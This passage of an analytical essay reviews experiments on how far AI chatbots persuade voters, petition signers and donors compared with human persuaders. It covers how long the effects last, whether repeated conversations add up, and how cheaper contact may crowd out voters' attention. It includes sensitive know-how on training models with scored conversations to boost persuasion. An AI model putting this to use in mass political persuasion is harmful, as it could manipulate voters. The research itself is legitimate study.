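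The scores on the transcripts were accurate but contained very little information about what worked. Each debater had held about 18 conversations. If one had used a particular argument in nine of them, comparing those with the other nine would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points, twice a debater's entire effect. Even an analyst with all 1,030 of the debaters' first-round conversations could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more.

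The AI's alternative replies were probably more useful, since a debater could see immediately what the AI did differently. The debaters copied it to some extent, writing messages that were 19 percent longer and contained more factual claims, but they couldn't type fast enough to match it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that eight hours of excellent coaching doesn't close the gap between debaters and the AI, but weak evidence about what people could learn from thousands of scored conversations.

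### Training a model on results

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models this kind of feedback on a much larger scale. Training the models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference to persuasion. Many of those conversations probably succeeded because the other person was easy to persuade, so the models were partly imitating conversations that had succeeded by luck.

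The researchers also used 56,283 more conversations to train a model to predict how much opinion would change at each turn. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the general method as producing several possible replies and using a trained judge to pick one. This kind of training produced the gains of up to 51 percent.

A model's conversations are as noisy as a canvasser's, but a developer can pool them all. If results varied by 18 points, splitting 56,283 conversations evenly between two approaches would be enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.4 points. Every copy of the model could then use the better approach the same day. A campaign can pool its canvassers' results too, as Working America did, but it has to retrain the canvassers, who may not follow the new script.

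Even with pooling, developers still need to find out whether people changed their minds. A campaign's chatbot receives people's replies but has no record of how they voted. If its developers trained it on replies alone, it might learn to get polite agreement. At Swayable's price of $2.50 per participant, detecting a 1-percentage-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome would cost about $196,000, so conversations matched with measured changes of opinion are valuable. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because others could use the scored versions to train persuasive models.

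### Slow learning or small differences

An individual canvasser is limited more by slow learning, because a whole career provides too little information to find most of the improvements that exist. A presidential campaign can pay for large experiments, so it is limited more by how little messages differ in their effects. Kalla and Broockman's average effect for contact near a general election is 0.13 points. If the 60 percent gain from knowing the best of ten advertisements applied to that average, it would add only about one voter per 1,250 people contacted.

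Faster learning helps more where the differences are larger, as they were among the 2018 advertisements and the voters Working America targeted. A machine would help most in such a contest if nobody had previously had the time or money to run experiments. It would still need enough people to learn from, and a water board election may not have 10,000 voters.

Learning from feedback also explains little of AI's current lead over human persuaders. The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose and had been instructed to use information. In the 2025 experiments, that instruction added only 2.3 points to the effect of a plain instruction.

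Training on results could extend the lead, and the 51 percent gain in 2025 suggests by how much, at least in paid surveys. The effect could exceed the 60 percent estimate for advertisements, because that estimate assumes a choice among the kinds of messages campaigns already produce, and a trained model might write better ones.

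## Allowing for firm opinions and for the step from opinion to action

A well-trained chatbot still has to deal with people who have already made up their minds. A firm opinion could resist persuasion in two ways. People might reject evidence against their own side, so that better evidence would be useless. Or they might accept it but already know so much that a few more facts make little difference. We can write the second possibility as an average of old and new information:

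*shift in opinion = m / (n + m) × (position the new facts support − current opinion)*

Here n is the number of facts a person's opinion already rests on, and m is the number of new ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter five new facts that together support a position of 80 on a 100-point scale. If she starts at 20 and knows ten facts, her opinion rises by 20 points. If she knows 200, it rises by about 1.5. In this model, the people who disagree most move furthest because their opinions start furthest from the position the new facts support. If people rejected opposing evidence, those who disagree most would hardly move.

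### Chatbots in three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested much the same kind of persuader on several audiences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki), and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

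| Contest | People | Gap between opposing chatbots, points | 95% interval | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 | 11.4 |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover chatbots with the standard instructions. The gap is the difference between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both were equally persuasive, each had a persuasion effect of about half the gap. Comparing people before and after the conversation supports this for Canada and Poland, where each of the four chatbots moved people by about 5 points.

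News coverage gave larger figures because it concentrated on opponents. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. These before-and-after changes may slightly overstate the effect. Some people who give an extreme answer at first give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between, and without a neutral control group the researchers can't subtract that drift.

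The American effect is also less impressive next to political advertising, because the two effects look similar in size. The average effect of the 49 advertisements tested in 2016 converts to about 1.2 points out of 100, and one chatbot's share of the American gap is 1.4. The scales aren't identical, since one rates a single candidate and the other compares two. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, nevertheless describe the American effect as larger than the average effect of political advertisements.

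Still, the results count against the idea that partisans ignore opposing evidence. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, so much of the persuasion depended on information. Opponents also moved further than supporters, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because many supporters started at or near the end of the scale and had little or no room to move further.

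### Why Americans moved less

The gap in Canada and Poland was more than three times the American one. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a published reply to the journal's referees, Rand (2025) suggests that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so further facts had less effect. In the formula, n was very large. Carney and Nawrocki, by contrast, had never held elected office before 2025. The explanation also fits the finding within the experiments that people who were more involved in politics moved less. But these people may also be more loyal to a party, so the finding doesn't settle whether knowledge or loyalty made them harder to persuade.

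Part of the difference comes from the subject of the conversation. Half the Americans discussed the candidates' personalities, while the Canadians and Poles discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them. Calculated from the published regression, the American gap was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 2.0 for those about personality. The difference is still big when like is compared with like, at 3.8 points against 10.

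A lack of room on the scale can't explain the rest. It limits how far Harris supporters can move towards Harris, but committed Trump supporters had almost the whole scale to cross and moved only about four points. The choice of model probably doesn't explain it either, because the three models compared in Canada and the two compared in Poland did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

One referee raised polarization and the two-party system as possible causes, but three countries are too few to separate these from familiarity with the candidates. The Massachusetts experiment narrows the possibilities a little, because its participants were also Americans, in the same autumn, and their opinions moved a lot. Even the 99 people who strongly opposed the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, with an interval from 6.0 to 23.7. So American voters in general aren't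 immovable. But the measure was less familiar than Trump and had no party labels, and either difference could have made it easier to argue about.

### Room to move

The 2026 experiments on British policy proposals allow a closer look at firm opinions because they compare AI with human persuaders on the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 audience characteristics changed the size of AI's lead. After correction for multiple tests, two did, including prior agreement with the proposal. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th.

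AI's larger lead over humans among sceptics doesn't show that it is especially good at persuading them, because the same pattern would appear if AI had the same relative advantage with everyone. Suppose AI closes 25 percent of the distance between a person's opinion and full agreement, and a human closes 13 percent. Someone who starts at 30 has 70 points of room, so AI moves her by 17.5 points and the human by 9.1, a lead of 8.4. Someone who starts at 70 has 30 points of room, so AI moves him by 7.5 points and the human by 3.9, a lead of 3.6. The starting points of 30 and 70 are invented, but these leads are nearly the same as the real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the pattern may partly reflect a lack of room. A researcher could find out how much by comparing the share of the remaining distance that each persuader closes.

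The other characteristic was knowledge of the issue. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. We would expect a drop like this, of about a quarter, if AI wins by supplying more facts, because knowledgeable people have already heard some of them. However, the lead measures AI's effect relative to that of human persuaders, so it may have shrunk because AI did worse with knowledgeable people or because humans did better.

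Many people who initially opposed a proposal changed their minds in these conversations. Among the initial opponents, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. Some of these changes must have been small shifts across the midpoint of the scale. The debaters had also picked the ten proposals because they expected to argue them well, so they probably avoided the subjects people are most stubborn about.

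### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns usually want people to do something, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes about either a petition or a neutral topic. They could then sign the petition on a separate page with their name and email address, and the researchers counted as signers only people who completed every step.

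The conversations improved opinions of the petitions and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

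Those correlations are very imprecise because they rest on so few data points. Rough intervals are about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The comparison between strategies is more convincing. In the second experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies. In the first experiment, the same kind of instruction had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on opinions (0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.07) but made almost no difference to signing.

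Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The researchers' checks suggest that this wasn't just due to a lack of room on the opinion scale. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among people on its own side and had no significant effect on the other side.

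A firm opinion isn't always an obstacle. Someone who already agrees with a petition but hasn't signed it may need only a reminder and a link. The evidence about claim density is about opinions, so it may not help a campaign get people to act.

### A pound for charity

In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the model to explain concretely what donations achieve. A control group of 341 people talked about something else.

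AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent (about 7p). The difference of 14.7 points is very unlikely to be luck, because its interval runs from 11.3 to 18.1. It is less certain that AI was three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

Most of AI's lead came from bigger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. Even if all those extra donors gave the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the 14.7p lead. The other 8.7p or more must have come from people who would have given something to a canvasser too. As with the petitions, much of the AI's effect was on people who were already willing.

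### Small acts and large ones

Giving a signature or a few pence is a real act, so it is better evidence than an answer on a scale, but it is still weak evidence about votes or large gifts. A conversation changes what people do only if it makes an act seem worth the effort or money when it didn't before, and usually far more people are close to that point when the act requires little of either. Suppose a conversation makes everyone willing to give 50p more than before. A request for £1 then gains the people who would previously have given at least 50p but less than £1, perhaps 200 in 1,000. A request for £50 gains only those who would have given at least £49.50 but less than £50, perhaps one in 1,000.

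The firm that employed the canvassers had raised an average of about £36.50 from each of its real donors to Save the Children. Those donors gave their own money, whereas the participants gave part of a bonus they had just received. Persuading someone to part with £36.50 may need trust that a canvasser can build on a doorstep and a chatbot can't, but the experiment didn't test this. Neither persuader's effect was still detectable in a new donation decision months later.

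One task in the petition experiments took some effort. People could click up to 100 times, earning 3p a click for the organization behind the petition. The conversations added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Hackenburg and colleagues describe all the behaviours they measured as relatively undemanding.

Votes differ from signatures in other ways too. The petition appeared as soon as the conversation ended, with nobody arguing against it, while a voter may have to wait weeks and hear from the other side. People can sign as many petitions as they like, but voting for one candidate means giving up another. Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote, and the chatbots raised stated support by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. They have no record of actual votes, because they told participants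 about the experiment before election day to avoid influencing the result.

### What remains of firm opinion as a limit

People who disagree can be persuaded once they are in a conversation, so disagreement is a weaker limit than the minimal-effects view implied. Familiarity with the candidate or issue is a stronger limit. One chatbot moved opinion by about 1.4 points in a presidential race that Americans had followed for months, 5 points in two other national elections and about 11 on an obscure ballot measure. Kalla and Broockman's average of zero near general elections fits the low end of this range, especially as their voters weren't paid to listen. A better persuader can't make voters forget what they know about Trump, though it can sometimes find a fact they haven't heard, such as the senator's abortion record in the Oregon mailer. Fewer such facts exist about famous candidates.

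Firm opinions may limit persuasion more by keeping people out of conversations than by helping them resist the arguments. Opposition supporters' preferences moved most, but Rand expects that getting them to talk to a chatbot will be a major challenge. All these experiments paid participants, so they can't show how many committed opponents would answer a text message from the other side. This part of the limit belongs in the earlier formula's engagement rate.

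## Allowing for forgetting and repetition

Someone who answers a campaign's text message and comes round to its view may drift back before election day. Retention, the last factor in the earlier formula, is a ratio of two effects:

*retention = effect at the later date / effect immediately after the message*

The initial and later effects are both differences from a control group. Suppose people who have just had a conversation about a sugar tax rate it 60 out of 100, while a control group rates it 50. Three months later, news coverage has raised the control group's rating to 53, and the conversation group's rating has fallen to 55. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 2, so retention is 20 percent. Without a control group at three months, we would compare the 55 with the original 50 and put retention at 50 percent.

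The simplest decay curve assumes that people lose the same proportion of the effect every month:

*effect after t months = initial effect × r^t*

Here r is the share of the effect that survives each month. If r is 0.8, half the effect is gone after about three months. Real forgetting often starts faster than this and then slows down, so it is risky to predict the effect at one date from the effect at another.

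### Advertisements that fade within days

Rick Perry's campaign in Texas let researchers randomize the launch date and volume of its television advertising, within a budget of about $2 million for television and radio (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). Pollsters interviewed voters every day. Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. A week later, the effect had faded to −0.2 points.

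J-PAL calculates that a week of advertising at the highest volume cost about $3 million and could shift 700,000 voters, at less than $5 per voter. But a campaign that wanted to keep those voters for six weeks would have to keep advertising and pay about $26 per voter.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated more closely how fast the effect of advertising fades. They matched advertising in the 75 largest American media markets to about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential race. An advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one shown during the previous six weeks. The effect halved about every four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, it halved every one or two days.

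These advertisements were not randomized, so other campaigning in the same places could have contributed to the effect. The researchers checked people who watched no television news and found no effect on them. They also found the same pattern in election results. Advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as those from the previous six weeks. A short-lived change of opinion can therefore still win a vote if it comes just before the election.

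Hill and colleagues think that most people judge a candidate by whatever comes to mind when somebody asks, so an advertisement affects their judgement only while they remember it. A smaller number of people update a running opinion as they hear each message, and keep that opinion after forgetting the message. This would explain why a small part of the effect in the presidential race lasted at least six weeks.

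The estimated half-life also depends on the type of curve fitted to the data. With the same presidential data, exponential decay gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power function, which falls quickly and then flattens out, gave two days and fitted slightly better.

The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. According to a summary in *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), about half of the effect disappeared in the first ten days and the rest held steady.

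### Deep canvassing as an exception

Some doorstep conversations have had effects that barely faded over three months. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested deep canvassing in Miami, where 56 canvassers had conversations of about ten minutes with voters about transgender people or, in the placebo group, recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to relate that experience to those of transgender people. The 501 people who came to the door received invitations to later surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit.

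The conversations made people more accepting of transgender people in every survey, at three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. They raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale called a "feeling thermometer". On a seven-point scale, support for a law against discrimination was 0.36 points higher than in the placebo group after six weeks and 0.30 points higher after three months. In between, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws, which lowered support in both groups. The conversations still had an effect at three months, by which time the advertisement's effect had disappeared.

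These figures imply that about 80 percent of the six-week effect on support for the law remained at three months, but the estimate is imprecise because the later effect has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The first survey also came three days after the visit, so it could not detect any effect that vanished overnight. Deep canvassing may look more durable than advertising partly because nobody measured its effect immediately after the visit.

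In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) also report durable changes from three more experiments, which they had preregistered (filed their plans for in advance). According to the abstract, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people.

If a different kind of conversation can raise retention this much, forgetting isn't purely an audience limit. But the subject may matter as much as the method. Many voters in Miami seem not to have known the word "transgender", and the conversations raised support for the law only in surveys that defined the word. These voters probably heard little about the subject afterwards. In Ohio, a 5.9-point shift disappeared between August and November 2016, while voters were hearing from both parties the whole time.

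A machine might be able to copy the part of deep canvassing that has a lasting effect. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated three uses of stories in these conversations and found support for "perspective-getting", in which voters hear about the experiences of somebody from the group. A chatbot can retell such a story, although it has none of its own. Instructing AI models to use deep canvassing worked poorly in the 2025 political experiments, but that result covers only the immediate effect. An approach that gains 5 points and keeps 80 percent of them has a larger lasting effect (4 points) than one that gains 13 and keeps 14 percent (about 1.8 points).

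### The machine record

In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the teacher's video each kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks. The longest earlier follow-up of AI persuasion was by Costello and colleagues, who measured belief in conspiracy theories two months after the conversations and described the reduction as durable.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone whom AI or human persuaders had talked to in their experiments. Of those who had discussed British policy proposals, 2,782 rated their agreement again five to ten months after the conversation, most at around ten months. They were about 69 percent of the original participants.

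| | Immediate effect, points | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% interval | Share retained | Range the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% | 3% to 26% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% | below zero to 26% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% | 9% to 43% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the intervals and treat the immediate effects as exact.

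AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from nearly 6 points to 1.5. AI kept 14 percent of its effect and human persuaders kept 5 percent, but this difference isn't good evidence that people remember AI's arguments better. If human persuaders had also kept 14 percent, their remaining effect would have been about 1 point, which is well inside their interval. AI's lead would then have been about 0.8 points, which is also consistent with the data. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as humans did.

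People seem to forget AI and human persuaders at similar rates, so forgetting looks like an audience limit for this kind of conversation. AI's lasting effect is larger mainly because its initial effect is larger. The researchers found no sign that AI's effect fades faster. They had thought it might, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of a reply, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

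The follow-up was not preregistered, so the researchers could have chosen the analysis after seeing the results. To limit this, they reused the statistical models they had registered for the immediate effects. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked to humans, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for people who didn't return.

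Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months can't easily be explained by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a fair argument, but only for the 1.9 points that remained. Some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness to begin with.

Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, when participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 percent of the bonus to 1.4 percent, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the lead had shrunk by the same average proportion each month as AI's effect on opinions did over ten months, about 6 percent of the bonus would have been left, which is just above the interval. So the effect on donations may have faded faster than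 the effect on opinions, or both may lose most of their strength in the first few months.

### Whether repeated messages add up

A campaign could respond to forgetting by repeating the conversation. Human canvassers can rarely afford to do this, but a program can do it every month for 5 cents a conversation, plus the cost of getting the person's attention. The effect would grow large only if later conversations add to what is left of earlier ones.

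Baum and colleagues tried to test this with partisan news. In 2017 they assigned Americans to read either an article about legalizing marijuana, in the style of Fox News or MSNBC, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, some of them read a second article on the same side. The researchers found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one, but the study was too small to have much chance of detecting a difference. No combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the interval for two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

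They calculated that even if two articles had exactly twice the effect of one, a simplified experiment would need 11,028 people to detect the difference, and their original design would need 33,083. They concluded that experiments of a realistic size can't determine whether the effects of partisan media accumulate.

Their work does show that the effect of a single exposure can last more than a day. In a later experiment, people who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up, on average, 0.49 more technology companies out of nine than people who watched a cookery video. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47 percent of the original effect.

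*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a more informative experiment, in which 2,588 people saw either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week after the messages, durability was 32 percent with one message and 83 percent with three. But three messages produced no more persuasion in absolute terms than one. After eight weeks the difference in durability had disappeared, and only 6 to 8 percent of people in either group remained persuaded.

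The later messages therefore seem to have restored the effect that had faded rather than increased it beyond its earlier level. If the effects of messages a week apart had added together, and 32 percent of each effect had survived a week, the total effect after the third message would have been about 40 percent larger than after the first. An experiment of this size might not detect such a gain if one message had only a small effect, so the result is evidence against simple addition but doesn't rule it out.

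Repetition can also irritate people. In Skurka and Keating (2024), *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, participants saw advertisements about distracted driving every day for nearly two weeks. Compared with a control group, they thought more about the messages and showed more reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, but their attitudes were no different. Most reactions, including fatigue, stayed level over the two weeks, but anger rose steadily with each exposure.

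Advertisers use the term "wear-out" for the loss of effect from showing the same thing too often. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) found a milder version in a repeated experiment with Dutch political advertisements. People rated the advertisements a little worse each day, but the decline slowed and ratings later recovered. Chu suggests that leaving time between showings may reduce wear-out. These results concern how people rated the advertisements, not whether their opinions changed.

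Chu also tracked the Facebook advertisements that Dutch voters saw in the two and a half months before the 2021 election. People who saw more advertisements for a party were slightly more likely to vote for it, especially if they knew little about politics. Parties and Facebook chose who saw the advertisements, so some of those voters may have favoured the party already.

### A conversation every month

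If each conversation has an immediate effect of E, a share r survives until the next one, and the effects simply add, then the total climbs towards a peak of

*E / (1 − r)*

In the September 2026 figures, E is 12.9 points. If AI's effect decayed exponentially to 1.9 points over ten months, r is about 0.83. At that rate, monthly conversations would eventually raise agreement by 74 points. If people lost half the effect every month, the increase would peak at about 26 points.

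The larger figure, 74 points, is implausible because most people start too high on the scale to rise that far. Someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 50, and by this calculation the effect would pass that limit at the sixth conversation. With the two ends of the follow-up's interval, 0.4 and 3.3 points, the calculated peak ranges from 44 to 101 points, and the upper figure exceeds the whole scale.

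A more realistic decay curve barely changes the estimated peak. Opinions probably fade faster at first than exponential decay from the ten-month figure implies. That curve predicts 80 percent retention after five weeks, but only 57 percent of the chatbot's effect remained in the tuition experiment. If 60 percent survives the first month and the rest then fades steadily to 1.9 points at ten months, the peak is still about 66 points. Losing half every month gives a more believable peak, but it would leave only about 0.01 points after ten months, which the follow-up rules out.

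So the weaker assumption is that a second conversation adds as much as the first. By then the person has heard the best arguments, and their view has less room to shift. The table shows the peak for someone who starts at 50, under two alternatives to this assumption.

| What later conversations do | Peak if 83% survives each month | Peak if 50% survives each month |
|---|---|---|
| Add as much as the first | 74 points | 26 points |
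| Close the same share of the remaining distance | 33 points | 21 points |
| Only restore what people have forgotten | 13 points | 13 points |

The second row assumes that every conversation closes 26 percent of the remaining distance to full agreement, which is equivalent to a gain of 12.9 points from a starting point of 50. The third row is closest to what happened with the climate messages. The assumptions about how the effects of repeated conversations add up matter more than the speed of forgetting, and nobody has tested them with AI conversations. Participants in the 2026 experiments often had more than one conversation, but within each study they discussed a different issue every time.

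Even if repetition only restores the effect, an effect that returned to 13 points every month would be worth far more to a campaign than one that faded to 2. Running the program for monthly conversations would cost 60 cents a year for each person. Finding the person again each time could cost much more. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each conversation through Meta, which would come to $44 a year. People may also refuse. If 70 percent of them agreed to each further conversation, only about 20 in every 1,000 who had the first would have the twelfth. A chatbot that people already use every day avoids both problems, if they are willing to keep talking about the issue.

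In general elections, early contact has had larger effects than late contact, but those effects faded. Late contact has had almost no effect on average, so waiting until just before the vote may not help, though it might help other campaigns that need opinions to hold on one particular day. Starting early and repeating the conversation could work if the later conversations preserved a change that they could no longer produce by themselves.

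An experiment on accumulation is much more practical with AI than it was with news articles, because one conversation has a larger effect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a conversation's effect of 12.9 points is about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the Fox article. The required sample size falls with the square of the effect, so an experiment with AI would need about 800 people, where Baum and colleagues needed 11,028.

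Researchers could randomly assign people to have six monthly conversations about one issue, a single conversation about it in the sixth month, or six monthly conversations about a neutral topic. If r is 0.83, the group with six persuasive conversations should finish about 51 points above the neutral group if effects add, 32 if each conversation closes a share of the remaining distance, and 13 if each conversation only restores what people have forgotten. The group with a single conversation should finish 13 points above the neutral group in all three cases. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to a group, even people who stopped replying, or the results would describe only the people most willing to continue.

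Surveying everyone again ten months later would then test whether repetition makes a change of opinion last after the conversations stop. The results from the climate messages suggest it doesn't. Detecting a rise from 1.9 points to 3.8 would take about 1,400 people per group at the follow-up, assuming a standard deviation of 18 points. That would mean recruiting roughly 2,000 per group if the dropout rate is the same as in 2026.

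## Predicting how audiences adapt when contact becomes cheap

A participant in an experiment on monthly conversations would hear from one chatbot, but in a real election several campaigns and pressure groups might text her in the same week. Most experiments have also paid people to listen, and have measured their responses while machine persuasion is still new. People may respond differently once it is common, and the history of telephone polls, letters and job applications gives some idea of how.

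### A model of crowding

Suppose the voters in a district will have A conversations with campaigns this season, however many messages they get. Each conversation is worth v to the campaign that has it, and each message costs c. If campaigns send n messages between them, each message has an A/n chance of starting a conversation, so it is worth vA/n on average. Campaigns gain by sending more messages until that value falls to c, which happens when

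*n = vA / c*

If voters are willing to have 10,000 conversations, each worth $4 to a campaign, and a text costs 4 cents, campaigns send 1 million texts and get replies to 1 percent of them. If the price of a text falls to 0.4 cents, they send 10 million and get replies to 0.1 percent. Voters still have 10,000 conversations, and campaigns still spend $40,000, because they put all the savings into extra texts.

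A campaign that gets the lower price before its rivals does gain. Suppose it was sending 100,000 of the million texts and having 1,000 of the conversations. For the same money, it can now send a million texts while its rivals still send 900,000 between them, which gives it about 5,300 conversations. When its rivals catch up, it falls back to 1,000, much as competing advertisements cancel each other out.

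Chatbots lower the cost of holding a conversation, not of sending a text, but they also lead campaigns to send more texts. Suppose a conversation is worth $8 to a campaign, which pays a worker $4 to hold it, so its net value, v, is $4. A chatbot that does the work for 5 cents raises v to $7.95. Campaigns then send almost twice as many texts, and the reply rate falls by about half, to 0.5 percent.

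Dividing A by n gives a reply rate of c/v, which we can use for a rough forecast. At the 1.2 percent that Vector Political reported in 2026, sending more texts is worthwhile if a conversation is worth over $3.40. In the Senate campaigns that Hewitt and colleagues simulated, untested advertising cost $200 per vote. If a conversation raises support by a lasting 5 percentage points, it is worth $10 of advertising, and texting would remain the better buy until the reply rate fell to 0.4 percent. But if the lasting effect is only 1 point, a conversation is worth $2 and campaigns are already sending too many texts. They might not notice, since even large retailers struggle to measure whether their advertising is profitable.

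### When the number of conversations changes

The number of conversations probably won't stay fixed. It could fall if people who get too many texts stop reading any of them. No single campaign has much reason to hold back, because when it annoys an uninterested voter with a text, most of the harm is to the other campaigns that might have texted her.

The number could also rise. Jessica Alter of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns told CBS News that some voters who don't want to talk to a stranger at the door are happy to talk to a chatbot. Vector's Marty Santalucia said that 10 to 20 percent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though he sells the service and nobody has checked the figure.

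The table shows what a tenfold cut in the price of a text does in each case. In the last two rows, 10 percent more messages means about 2.4 percent fewer conversations in one row and about 2.4 percent more in the other.

| Case | Messages | Conversations | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| Conversations stay fixed | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversations fall as messages rise | 6.3 million | 6,300 | 0.1% |
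| Conversations rise with messages | 21.5 million | 21,500 | 0.1% |

In every case, campaigns keep sending messages until the reply rate falls to 0.1 percent. A falling reply rate is therefore poor evidence that people have become less willing to talk, and we need to count conversations to find out whether they have.

The model doesn't cover a chatbot that people open themselves, because its owner sends no invitations.

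### What happened to the telephone

Telephone polls have the longest record of people becoming harder to reach. In 1997, 36 percent of the households that Pew Research Center sampled gave an interview. The share fell to 25 percent in 2000 and 9 percent in 2012, according to MarketingCharts (2012). Keeter, Hatley and colleagues found that it then stayed near 9 percent for about four years. It dropped to 7 percent in 2017 and 6 percent in 2018. Gallup's response rate fell from 28 percent in 1997 to 7 percent in 2017.

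Reaching people and persuading them to talk both became harder, but most of the drop in response rates came from people who answered and then refused. Pew reached an adult in 90 percent of households in 1997 and 62 percent in 2012, a fall of about a third. Dividing the response rates by these figures gives the share of contacted households that agreed to an interview, which fell by almost two thirds, from about 40 percent to 15 percent.

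Automated sales calls became cheap over this period, but polling did not. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) estimates that there were 3.4 billion robocalls a month and suggests that they may have reduced participation in polls, since a pollster's number looks just like a telemarketer's. In the model, pollsters and telemarketers share the same A. If campaign chatbots wear out people's patience with texts, volunteers who write their own could get fewer replies too.

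Robocalls can't explain the whole decline in response rates, which began long before the recent surge in calls. Pew also mentions privacy, lack of time and lack of interest. The decline was uneven. At the average pace from 1997 to 2012, the response rate would have reached about 6 percent by 2016, but it was still around 9 percent that year and fell to 6 percent in 2018. A few years of steady reply rates to campaign texts would therefore not show that voters had finished adapting.

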